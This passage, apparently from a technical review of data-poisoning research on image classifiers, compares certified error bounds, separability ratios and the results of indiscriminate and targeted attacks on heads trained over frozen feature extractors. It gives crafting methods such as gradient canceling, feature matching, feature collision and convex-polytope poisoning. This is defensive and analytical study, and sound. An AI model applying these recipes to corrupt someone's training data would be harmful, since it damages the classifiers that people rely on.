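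The proof starts from the fact that every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error is no higher than its average loss on clean data. Adding its loss on the poison cannot lower that bound. Training minimises this combined loss, so it is no higher than the clean classifier's combined loss. Under the clean classifier, no poisoned point can be further on the wrong side than the full width of the constraint set, which limits how much the poison can add to the loss.

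That last step assumes that the clean boundary lies within the constraint set's range along w_c. If the boundary lay outside that range, a poisoned point could be further from it than the width of the set, and the limit might not hold. The assumption is usually safe because the clean images normally belong to the constraint set and lie on both sides of the boundary.

The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the second is small when the constraint set is narrow. But the limit can be far above the true worst case. With class centres at ±3 and u = 10, the limit is 0.008 + 0.03 × 21, or 64%, while the true worst case is 0.32%.

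The proof also works with any other linear classifier in place of h_c, so Suya and colleagues searched for the one that gives the lowest limit on error. The limit was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached errors of 3.6% and 8.7%. The true worst case could be anywhere in between, so the limits do not prove that either data set is robust at a 3% budget. Suya and colleagues suspect that the real damage is well below the limits, partly because the hinge loss counts a badly misclassified example as much more than one error. The limits are also only approximate, because they apply to error on the clean training examples, and test error is assumed to be about the same.

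Steinhardt, Koh and Liang introduced this approach in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) to assess classifiers that discard outliers. They assumed an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class, which makes the constraint set much smaller. With this filter, their limits were only 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish, even with a 30% budget. Much of the looseness in the limits without a filter therefore comes from the wide constraint set. More recently, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) derives global bounds on the damage to logistic regression, but leaves gaps for future work to reduce.

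### How well the ratios explain real results

The table gives the SVM results at a 3% budget, ordered from smallest to largest error increase. Adult is a set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary.

| Data set | Clean error | Error increase, in points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
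| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios group the data sets correctly. The three most resistant sets have the highest values of both ratios, and the two email sets have by far the lowest. The ratios do not rank the sets exactly, since Adult has the highest ratios but only the third-smallest increase. Logistic regression gave much the same pattern.

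Clean error poorly predicts how vulnerable a dataset is to poisoning. Removing the emails nearest the decision boundary cut clean error on the Enron dataset from 2.9% to 0.2%, but poisoning then did slightly more damage. The Adult dataset has a very high clean error, yet it is hard to raise that error much further by poisoning.

Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios in this table from test examples that the clean classifier got right. On all the test examples, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. They argue that the ratios for the full test set reflect the final error, which is high for Adult, while those for the correctly classified examples reflect the increase in error. This is reasonable, but leaving out the misclassified examples also makes the classes look further apart than they are. The choice makes much less difference for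 the other data sets.

Measuring damage by the ratio of poisoned to clean error would also change which tasks look robust. Poisoning multiplies the error on MNIST 6–9 by ten, from 0.3% to 3.0%, but multiplies the error on MNIST 4–9 by only 2.5.

Even the figures for the vulnerable data sets may be too low. Suya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a larger budget never makes the best attack weaker. An attacker can use the extra budget to add clean and poisoned examples in the same proportions as before, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged. But several attacks on Enron did less damage at higher budgets, so those attacks were not optimal.

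The resistance of MNIST 1–7 does not extend to MNIST as a whole. A classifier for all ten digits is only as well separated as its closest pair of classes. For ten-class logistic regression, the lowest Sep/SD is 1.15 and the lowest Sep/Size is 0.02, both close to Enron's values. These low values are consistent with the heavy damage Gradient Canceling did to that classifier. The damage was well above the budget even with clipped pixel values.

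The ratios are less useful for comparing different kinds of classifier. Suya and colleagues computed them from the features of two cleanly trained networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small CNN on MNIST. ResNet-18 had the better values (a Sep/SD of 6.36 against 4.58 and a Sep/Size of 0.24 against 0.10), but Gradient Canceling reduced its accuracy more. All layers of both networks were trained on the poisoned data, so their final features were not the ones Suya and colleagues had measured.

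### Making MNIST 1–7 easier to poison

The seven data sets differ in many ways, so a correlation across them does not show that separability or constraint size causes the difference. Suya and colleagues therefore also altered MNIST 1–7 and attacked it again at the same 3% budget.

In one experiment, poisoned images could have pixel values above the normal maximum of 1. The clean images stayed the same, so Sep/SD did not change. The other experiment replaced images far from the boundary with extra copies of the 3% of images closest to it.

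| Change to MNIST 1–7 | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Error increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Pixel range 2 times as wide | 6.25 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| Pixel range 5 times as wide | 6.25 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| Pixel range 10 times as wide | 6.25 | 0.02 | 15.6 |
| 1 extra copy of near-boundary images | 5.78 | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| 6 extra copies | 4.75 | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 10 extra copies | 4.55 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

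The wider pixel range is the best evidence that the size of the constraint matters, because nothing else about the task changed. The attack is hypothetical, since an image file cannot store such values, but it shows that MNIST 1–7 resists poisoning partly because the image format limits pixel values.

The copying experiment is harder to interpret because it changed both ratios. Doubling the pixel range and adding ten copies both gave a Sep/Size of 0.12, but error rose by 3.6 points with the doubled range and 8.1 points with the copies. The lower Sep/SD with copying probably explains much of that difference. With six extra copies, MNIST 1–7 had ratios close to those of MNIST 4–9, and its error rose by a similar amount, 6.8 points compared with 6.6.

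However, part of the effect may come from the test data, because Suya and colleagues added the copies to it as well as to the training data. Images close to the boundary are the first to be misclassified when it moves, so a test set with more of them will show a larger increase in error even if the boundary doesn't move any further.

### Dogfish: strong features but wide room for poison

Dogfish is the most relevant of these data sets to the value of good features, because its inputs come from a strong pretrained network. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) took 900 training photos of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. The head they trained on a frozen InceptionV3 classified 591 of 600 test photos correctly. Later work on indiscriminate attacks uses these photos' feature vectors as its data set.

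At a 3% budget, poisoning adds more than three times as many points of error to the SVM on these features as on MNIST 1–7, even though the features are very good by the usual standard. The SVM's clean error is 0.8%, lower than on MNIST 1–7, and the class averages are more than five standard deviations apart.

The likely reason is the low Sep/Size. Suya and colleagues let each feature of a poisoned example take any value between the lowest and highest in the clean data. An attacker can push all 2,048 features to harmful extremes at once, so the space of allowed poisoned examples is about 20 times as wide as the gap between the class averages. On MNIST 1–7, that space is only about four times as wide as the gap. When they widened the pixel range of MNIST 1–7 until its Sep/Size was also 0.05, the damage was 7.8 points, almost the same as on Dogfish. The close match is partly luck, since the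 two tasks also differ in Sep/SD, but it supports the explanation.

In practice an attacker might do less damage than this. The attack set feature vectors directly, and there may be no image that InceptionV3 maps to those vectors. Someone who has to submit actual photos may have far fewer feature vectors to choose from than the constraint set allows.

However, the 7.9-point figure understates the attack's effect on the test photos, which the attacker could see in advance. At a 3% budget, the error was 31.8% on the test photos and 6.5% on the clean training photos. Even a 0.1% budget, or about two poisoned examples, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%. Suya and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to the test set, so their main results for Dogfish take both training and test photos into account.

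Such a gap is possible because Dogfish has more features than training photos. The training photos barely vary along some directions in feature space, so the weights can change along those directions without affecting many training predictions. A larger training set would probably leave fewer such directions, so it is unclear how vulnerable Dogfish would remain with the same extractor and many more photos.

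### Vulnerable groups in a robust data set

A small increase in error averaged over the whole test set can hide serious damage to a small group. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how much poison an attacker needs for each group to make a linear SVM misclassify at least half of it.

On artificial two-dimensional data with poorly separated classes, nearly all groups were easy to attack. With well-separated classes, the difficulty depended much more on the group and on where it lay relative to the rest of the data. The best predictor of difficulty was how much the loss on clean data rises when a model misclassifies the group. If it rises only a little, a small amount of poison is enough to outweigh the increase.

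Rose and colleagues found the same relationship on the Adult dataset. Poison barely raises the overall error on Adult, but attacking some groups took much less of it than attacking others.

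## Do longer training and a deeper architecture produce features that resist poisoning?

The frozen InceptionV3 used for Dogfish separates dogs from fish almost perfectly, yet a 3% budget of poisoned features still did considerable damage. Dogfish uses only one extractor, so it can't show whether a better one would have reduced the damage. Testing that requires changing only the extractor while keeping the task and the attack the same. Suya and colleagues did this on a small scale, and their results favour longer training. Lu and colleagues later attacked heads on much stronger extractors and caused far larger losses, but mostly with poisoned features that no real photo could produce.

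### One task, six extractors

Suya and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network designed in the 1990s, and the much deeper ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. They trained LeNet until it stopped improving, and saved copies of ResNet-18 after 1, 50, 90, 100 and 120 *epochs*, or passes through the training images. They then froze LeNet and the five ResNet-18 copies, computed each one's features for the CIFAR-10 photos of trucks and ships, and trained a linear head on each set of features to tell the two apart.

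Next, Suya and colleagues poisoned the heads' training data, with a budget of 3% according to their conference slides. They wrote the poisoned feature vectors directly instead of altering images. As on Dogfish, each feature had to stay within its range in the clean data. An engineer with a few trustworthy images could enforce a similar rule by computing each feature's range from them and discarding any example that falls outside those ranges.

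The values here are approximate because the individual results appear only as points on a chart. Sep/SD, the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within classes, ranged from about 4 to 6. Sep/Size, the same gap relative to the width of the constraint set, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.35. The chart's axis for error increase runs from 0 to 6 percentage points. Better extractors had higher values for both ratios and lost less accuracy.

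At a Sep/Size of 0.15, the region open to the attacker is nearly seven times as wide as the gap between the classes. At 0.35, it is a little under three times as wide. Changing only the extractor altered Sep/SD on the truck-and-ship task about as much as switching from the vulnerable 4–9 digit pair to the resistant 1–7 pair.

The correlation between error increase and each ratio was −0.98. A correlation of −1 means that all the points lie on a falling straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. For the ResNet-18 copies alone, the correlation between error increase and the number of epochs was −0.95.

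### Classes the extractor has never seen

All six extractors had trained on the truck and ship photos with correct labels. An engineer who has those photos and labels could train the head on them and ignore untrusted data. Suya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with extractors trained only on the other eight classes. They also added copies of ResNet-18 saved after 25 and 75 epochs.

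The table gives the correlations with error increase in both versions.

| Compared with error increase | Extractors trained on all ten classes | Extractors that never saw trucks or ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sep/SD, all networks | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| Sep/SD, ResNet-18 only | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sep/Size, all networks | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| Sep/Size, ResNet-18 only | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| Number of epochs, ResNet-18 only | −0.95 | −0.99 |

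Longer training was still associated with less damage in the repeat, and Suya and colleagues stress that the overall finding is similar. But the level of damage was very different, with a chart scale that reaches 22.5 points instead of 6. Sep/SD ranged only from about 3.2 to 3.8, below nearly all the values in the original test, and Sep/Size from about 0.06 to 0.20. At the lowest Sep/Size, the attacker's region was about 17 times as wide as the gap between the classes.

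Whether an extractor has learned the classes in question may therefore matter at least as much as how long it trained. A likely reason is that a network that learns to tell eight other classes apart is not directly trained to separate trucks from ships. Using an extractor on classes it has not learned is also the more realistic case, since people usually download a pretrained network for a task it was not trained on.

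### How much the correlations prove

The original test has six extractors and the repeat has eight. The repeat's correlation is −0.66, with a usual 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to slightly above zero. Suya and colleagues call this correlation strong, but the true correlation could be zero. The original test's correlation of −0.98 is more certain, with an interval from about −0.82 to almost −1. Both intervals are too narrow because they assume independent points, and most of the extractors are copies of one network saved during the same training run.

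The one-epoch network also strongly influences the original result for training length. The other four copies trained for 50 to 120 epochs, so the one-epoch copy accounts for more than half of the variance in training length. A network that had seen each image only once would unsurprisingly produce poor features. The repeat has a better spread of training lengths and a stronger correlation, −0.99, which suggests that the damage kept falling well after the first epochs. Suya and colleagues consider the change from −0.95 to −0.99 too small to mean anything with so few networks.

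There is much less evidence about architecture, since it comes from one LeNet. In the repeat, leaving out LeNet strengthens the correlation with Sep/SD from −0.66 to −0.90, so LeNet did not fit the same trend as the ResNet-18 copies. A proper test of depth would require training several networks of different depths, several times each, and comparing them at the same clean accuracy.

It is also unclear which property of the better features made them more resistant to poisoning. In the original test, Sep/SD and Sep/Size rose together, so we can't separate their effects using the two correlations. Widening the pixel range of MNIST 1–7 isolated the effect of Size, but no experiment has isolated the effect of Sep/SD as cleanly. Longer training also changes many things about a network besides these two ratios.

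The constraint set's limits come from the lowest and highest clean values of each feature, so one very unusual photo can widen the set. An extractor that produces fewer extreme values will have a narrower constraint set and a better Sep/Size, even if it places typical trucks and ships no further apart. That may be an advantage, but only if the engineer discards examples outside the limits, because otherwise an attacker can exceed those limits.

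Comparing extractors by error increase alone can also be misleading. Suppose extractor A has a clean error of 2% and poisoning adds 6 percentage points, while extractor B has a clean error of 6% and poisoning adds 3. B's error increases by half as much, but its error after the attack is higher, at 9% against 8%. Suya and colleagues did not publish clean errors for their extractors, though they warn that clean error needs to be considered, especially when the extractor was not trained on the task's classes. Longer training on eight other classes could discard information that the head needs to recognise trucks and ships.

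Clean error would cancel out the benefit entirely only if it rose by as much as the damage fell. That seems unlikely between the first and last copies of ResNet-18 in the repeat, where the drop in damage was apparently large, but it is more plausible between, say, 90 and 120 epochs. Suya and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which the extractor also trains on a small number of clean images from the new task.

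In a blog post about the *NeurIPS 2023* paper, Suya (2023) calls the extractor experiments preliminary. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the training-length comparison with newer extractors. Obvious candidates would be CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels.

### Larger extractors can give the attacker more to work with

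Deeper networks often produce longer feature vectors. The standard LeNet has 84 features before its last layer, ResNet-18 has 512 and ResNet-50 has 2,048. A head on a longer vector has more weights, and there is a theoretical reason to think that extra weights help an attacker.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression with a defence built into training, which limits how far any single example can pull the weights. Even so, a poisoner can steer such a model to any weights they like once the number of parameters D satisfies

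$$D \;\ge\; 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2},$$

where H is the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. At a 3% budget, H/P is about 33, so the threshold is roughly 188,000 parameters. A two-class head on ResNet-50 has 2,049, far too few. It would cross the threshold only at a budget of about 29%.

The result also assumes that the honest feature vectors are random and equally likely to point in any direction. A trained extractor is useful because its features are not spread out this way. In experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, Hoang used random features and found a trade-off: more expressive models were also easier to poison. Random features add weights without learning anything about the classes, whereas a larger trained extractor may add weights and also separate the classes better. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that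 a bigger network is safer, but it doesn't show that a bigger network is more vulnerable at realistic budgets.

### Attacking a head on a trusted extractor

Lu and colleagues considered an engineer who collects images to train a new head on a trustworthy frozen extractor. They asked how much damage an attacker could do by adding images to that training set. They assumed that the attacker knows the extractor's weights, the clean images and the training procedure. The first assumption is reasonable for a popular extractor, because anyone can download its weights.

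Lu and colleagues used extractors trained by *contrastive learning*, in which the network receives two altered copies of each image and learns, without labels, to give the copies similar features and to give different images different features. In the setting they call "fine-tuning", a ResNet-18 was trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, and a head was then trained on the same images with labels. In the setting they call "transfer learning", a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs, and the head was trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 89.71% with fine-tuning and 93.03% with transfer learning. A 3% poisoning budget allowed 1,500 poisoned images to be added to 50,000 clean ones.

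The most direct attack was Gradient Canceling (GC), which adjusts poisoned images until training on them keeps the model's weights at values that give poor accuracy. Here it had to control only the head's weights. With no limits on pixel values, it cut accuracy by 29.54 points on the pretraining data set and 39.35 points on the new one. The poisoned images were noise, with pixel values about 100 times as large as those of clean images on the pretraining data set and 290 times as large on the new one.

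No ordinary image file can hold such values, and even a simple check would find them. *SaTML Rebuttal*, the replies to the conference's reviewers, reports that Sever, a filter that removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients, reduced the loss on the pretraining data set from 29.54 points to 1.10.

Lu and colleagues then limited pixel values to the clean range and added a penalty for differing from the original photo. Under these limits, the same attack lowered accuracy by 2.50 points on the pretraining data set and 4.40 on the new one. TGDA, the attack that follows the gradient through training, was slightly less effective, lowering accuracy by 2.19 and 3.32 points.

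### Three stages, from bad weights to natural-looking images

The direct attack must find images that push the head toward bad weights and also look normal. Lu and colleagues suspected that the search was failing because these two goals are hard to optimise together, so they split the search into stages.

The attack starts with a target, which is a set of bad weights for the head. As in the original GC attack, these weights are made by directly changing cleanly trained ones. With the ResNet-18 extractor, the target head is 36.7 points less accurate than the clean head.

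They then look for poisoned feature vectors that would hold training at those weights, and ignore images for the moment. With the usual loss for a head with several classes, an example with features f(x) and label y pushes on the weights of class k by

$$\nabla_{w_k}\ell = \big(p_k - [y=k]\big)\,f(x),$$

where p_k is the probability that the head gives to class k, and [y = k] is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The push is therefore just the feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For 1,500 poisoned examples to cancel the pushes of 50,000 clean ones, the average poisoned push must be 33 times as large as the average clean push and point the opposite way.

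Poisoning the head is easier than it sounds because clean examples push in many directions and largely offset each other. Lu and colleagues found poisoned feature vectors that were only slightly outside the normal range. Inserting them directly into the head's training data lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, almost exactly the drop seen with the target head.

Finally, they search for images that produce these features. One method trains a *decoder*, a network that turns features back into an image. A plain decoder produced blurry pictures. Adding shortcuts that pass it details from the extractor's earlier layers produced very good pictures. But those details dominated the result, so the images stayed close to the original photos and their features far from the target. This led to a loss of 4.22 points on the pretraining data set.

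*Feature matching* worked better. For each target vector ζ, the attacker picks the clean photo x₀ whose features are already closest to it, then changes the pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(x)-\zeta\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2 .$$

Lu and colleagues adapted the method from the dog-and-fish attack. The first term pulls the features toward the target, and the second keeps the image close to the photo. A larger β makes the images look more natural but weakens the attack. At β = 0.25, pixel values stayed in the normal range and the loss was 6.30 points. At β = 0.05, the loss rose to 14.37 points, but pixel values were 5.5 times the normal range and a person could easily spot the noise.

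On the new data set, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.53 points even in the strictest setting. However, 181 of the 1,500 images had abnormally large pixel values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop shrank to 7.21 points. About an eighth of the images had therefore caused two thirds of the drop in accuracy.

The Sever filter reduced the damage from the natural-looking feature-matching images only from 6.30 to 5.60 points. These images are therefore a more serious threat than the noise images, even though the noise images did nearly five times as much damage to an unprotected head.

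Increasing the poisoning budget was less effective than using better images. Raising the budget from 3% to 10% increased the loss caused by feature matching on the pretraining data set by only 1.08 points, from 6.30 to 7.38. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, the loss reached 20.54 points.

Mismatched labels probably weaken the attack. The attacker computes each target vector for a particular label, but the poisoned image later takes the label of the photo it starts from. If the two differ, the image no longer pushes the weights in the intended direction, because that direction depends on the label. An attack that kept the labels consistent might do more damage.

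### Does a better extractor lose less accuracy?

Lu and colleagues tested several other extractors and tasks at the same 3% budget. The *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, instead of scanning it with small filters. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photos, and PatchCamelyon has microscope images of lymph node tissue, labelled by whether they contain cancer. The last four columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The feature-matching figures are for β = 0.25 with abnormal images removed.

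| Extractor and task for the head | Clean accuracy | Poisoned features written directly | GC images, no limits | Natural-looking GC images | Natural-looking images from feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10; CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 36.61 | 29.54 | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 43.02 | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| CLIP ResNet-50; CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 42.99 | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
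| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet; CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 46.51 | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 37.99 | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 50.00 | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The vision transformer is the best extractor here by the usual measure, but it offered no protection against an attacker who could write features directly. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 52.4%, a larger drop than the ResNet-50's, and it ended up barely more accurate than the ResNet-50.

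These very large losses are a poor basis for ranking extractors, though, because the choice of target determined them. In every row, writing features directly lowered accuracy by nearly as much as the target head itself loses, which is 46.53 points for the vision transformer. A different target might have produced a different ranking, and the worst possible loss could be higher for any extractor.

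The four CIFAR-10 rows, which use natural-looking images, give a more useful comparison. Clean accuracy ranges from 89.7% to 98.9%, and feature matching lowered it by 6.3 to 7.2 points in every row. Better features did not noticeably reduce this damage, but they left a more accurate classifier after poisoning. The poisoned vision transformer was still 92.6% accurate, almost as accurate as the unpoisoned ResNet-50, while the poisoned ResNet-50 was 85.8% accurate.

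Whether the vision transformer is more robust than the ResNet-50 depends on the measure. Poisoning raised both models' error by about the same amount, and the transformer's final error was about half the ResNet-50's. But the transformer's error grew almost sevenfold, from 1.1% to 7.4%, while the ResNet-50's doubled. The transformer is still the better choice for an engineer who only wants an accurate classifier.

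Clean accuracy was also a poor guide to poisoning resistance when the extractor stayed the same and the task changed. The ResNet-50 gave nearly equal clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, but feature matching did more than twice as much damage on PatchCamelyon. When the attacker could write features directly, accuracy on PatchCamelyon fell to 29%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

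Lu and colleagues attribute the damage on PatchCamelyon to how much tissue scans differ from the everyday photos in ImageNet. That fits the truck-and-ship repeat, where extractors that had not trained on the classes gave much weaker protection. But the PatchCamelyon head had only 5,000 training images, a tenth as many as the other heads, and 150 poisoned ones. The small training set may itself have made the head easier to poison, as on Dogfish, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

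The same problem affects their broader conclusion that heads are easier to poison on a new data set than on the pretraining data. The two main settings differ in architecture, number of features and pretraining method. The ResNet-50 also used images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side, giving them 49 times as many pixel values. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 2.50 and 4.40 points.

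In their replies to reviewers, Lu and colleagues report two further checks. They had first tried the attacks on a pretrained Inception-V3, a weak extractor for this task with a clean accuracy of about 78%, and saw the same pattern. They also used the noise images made for ResNet-18 against a pretrained ResNet-50. Accuracy fell by 6.23 points instead of 29.54, so an attacker who guesses the wrong extractor loses most of the effect, though a well-known public extractor is easier to guess.

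### Separation and reach

In both studies, an attacker wrote features directly into a head's training data at a 3% budget. The chart for the original truck-and-ship test goes up to 6 points of damage, while Lu and colleagues' heads lost between 37 and 50 points. Labels probably explain part of the difference. The truck-and-ship extractors had learned from labelled trucks and ships, which directly rewards a network for moving the classes apart. Contrastive learning uses no labels, and the chart for the repeat without trucks and ships also extends to much larger losses.

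The number of classes may also contribute, since a ten-class head is only as well separated as its closest pair of classes, but it can't be the whole explanation because PatchCamelyon has two classes and lost the most. The attacks and the heads' training also differed. Lu and colleagues did not measure Sep/SD or Sep/Size, so it isn't possible to check whether those ratios would have predicted their results.

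The findings are easier to reconcile by asking how much push the attacker needs and how much the permitted examples can supply. If ḡ is the average push of the clean examples at the bad weights, poison can cancel it only if

$$\|\bar g\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\max_{(x,y)\in C}\|\nabla_w\,\ell(x,y)\| .$$

Separation mainly affects the left side. When two classes overlap, their misclassified images have similar features and opposite labels, so their pushes largely cancel and ḡ is small. When the classes are far apart and the head misclassifies many trucks, the trucks' feature vectors are similar and all push the same way, so each poisoned example has less effect. This is consistent with the lower damage that Suya and colleagues measured with better extractors.

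The right side depends on which features the attacker can reach. For the vision transformer, the loss was 46.5 points when the attacker wrote features directly and 6.3 when the attacker used natural-looking images, with the same extractor, clean data and budget. That difference is much larger than any difference between extractors in the table. Suya and colleagues did not test which features an attacker can reach, because their attacker never had to produce an image. Longer training might move the classes apart but also make features more sensitive to small pixel changes, which would help on the left side and hurt on the right.

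The protection that comes from the attacks' limited reach may not last. Switching from the direct attack to feature matching, with no change to the extractor, raised the damage from natural-looking images on the pretraining data set from 2.50 points to 6.30, and Lu and colleagues say their method still can't reproduce the target features exactly. Earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch also looked weak until researchers found a better way to optimise them.

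Lu and colleagues find it surprising that their target features are hard to match, since tiny pixel changes can move an image's features a long way. But matching a target requires moving the features to an exact place. In the dog-and-fish attack, the target features came from a real photo, so at least one natural image had them. Lu and colleagues compute their targets from gradients, so there may be no natural-looking image with features close to them.

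## Can a poisoned image still change one chosen prediction when the features are strong?

A targeted attack is easier than an indiscriminate one because it has to change only one prediction, and the features it has to match come from a real photo.

### Matching the target's features

The simplest such attack is *feature collision*. It starts from two photos. The *target* x_t is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify, say a fish. The *base* x_b is an ordinary photo from the class the attacker wants the model to predict, say a dog. Shafahi and colleagues compute the poisoned image as

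$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2 .$$

Lu and colleagues later built feature matching from the same two terms. In each round, the attacker takes a gradient step that brings the poisoned image's features closer to the target's, then moves the poisoned image's pixels part of the way back to the base photo. The attacker stops after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the feature distance between the poisoned image and the target falls below 3 units, the smallest distance between any two training photos.

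The attacker needs the extractor's weights to compute f, but doesn't need to see the victim's training data.

### How training the head moves the target

Take a two-class head whose score s(x) = wᵀf(x) + b is positive for "dog". After clean training, the poisoned image has a negative score because its features look like a fish's. Its label is "dog", so its loss is high. With the logistic loss, one step of gradient descent on this image changes the score of any other image x by

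$$\Delta s(x)=\eta\,(1-q)\,\big(f(x_p)^\top f(x)+1\big),$$

where η is the step size and q is the probability of "dog" that the head currently gives the poisoned image. The target has nearly the same features as the poisoned image, so its score rises by nearly the same amount. Other fish usually have less similar features, so their scores rise less, and their own correct labels pull them back. The target isn't in the training set, so it has no label of its own to pull it back.

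Training continues until the poisoned image is on the dog side of the boundary. The two scores can never be far apart, because

$$|s(x_t)-s(x_p)|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|f(x_t)-f(x_p)\| .$$

If the poisoned image is on the dog side and is farther from the boundary than from the target in feature space, the target must also be on the dog side.

### One image against InceptionV3

A single poisoned image made the classifier head on the frozen InceptionV3 misclassify the chosen target image in every dog-and-fish trial. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, so an engineer watching overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Most of the decision boundary's rotation happened in the first of 100 passes through the data, which suggests that stopping training early wouldn't have helped.

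A year earlier, Koh and Liang had attacked the same kind of classifier by using influence functions to alter photos already in the training set. Changing one training photo flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test photos that the clean head got right. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang ran 100 rounds of optimisation for each target, while the later attack ran up to 1,000, which accounts for part of the gap between 57% and 100%.

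Shafahi and colleagues warn that their 100% success rate isn't generally possible, because the head they trained had more weights than training images. A head trained on many more images than it has weights may have to misclassify some of them, and a poisoned image labelled "dog" but with a fish's features is likely to be one of these. Adding cats as a third class brought in 900 more images but also another set of weights, so the head still had more weights than images. The attack still worked on all 100 targets.

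The spare weights explain why the head learned the poisoned label, but not why such a good extractor gave a dog photo the features of a fish. InceptionV3 reduces about 268,000 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, so many different images must have nearly the same features. Its training separates ordinary dogs from ordinary fish, but barely constrains the features of the unnatural images in between. With so many pixels, a very small change to each one can also add up to a large change in the features. Consistent with this, the attack needed fewer rounds when the base photo had a higher resolution.

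### When the whole network trains

Feature collision works much less well when the victim trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, then trained all its layers for another 10 epochs with one poisoned image added to the data. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog image's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes.

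To stop the network from separating the two, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base photo before computing the collision:

$$x_b\;\leftarrow\;0.3\,x_t+0.7\,x_b .$$

The attack also used about 50 poisoned images made from different base photos, so that no single correction could separate all of them from the target. The target then moved into the wrong class along with the poisoned images. This worked about 60% of the time when the aim was to make the classifier label a bird as a dog. The attack failed if the blending, the varied base photos or the collision was left out.

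*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) later showed that an attack on a fully trained network doesn't need a feature collision. The attack simulates two training steps on many partly trained networks and adjusts the poisoned images to lower the loss on the attacker's chosen label. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, the attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, and those images were not near the target in feature space. Against networks trained from scratch, feature collision failed at every budget tested, while the new attack succeeded 72% of the time on a ResNet20 with 1% of the data poisoned.

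### Extractors the attacker has not seen

A poisoned image whose features match the target's in one extractor often fails to match them in another, because each network maps images to features differently. An attacker can try to fix this by matching the target in many substitute networks at once, but meeting all these constraints makes parts of the target visible in the poisoned image, such as a fish's tail.

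Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed the goal. Their *convex polytope* attack uses several poisoned images that surround the target in feature space, so that none of them has to be close to it. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of those of k poisoned images,

$$f(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(x_p^{(j)}),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1 .$$

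A linear head's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisoned images. If the head classifies all of them as ships, it must classify the target as a ship too. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the region the poisoned images enclose, some linear head classifies every poisoned image as a ship and still classifies the target correctly.

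One attack used 18 substitute networks to craft five poisoned ship images, which were meant to make classifiers label frogs as ships. The classifier heads were trained on 500 images. The attack's success rate was near or above 50% on most of the eight victim networks, while feature collision never reached 50% on any.

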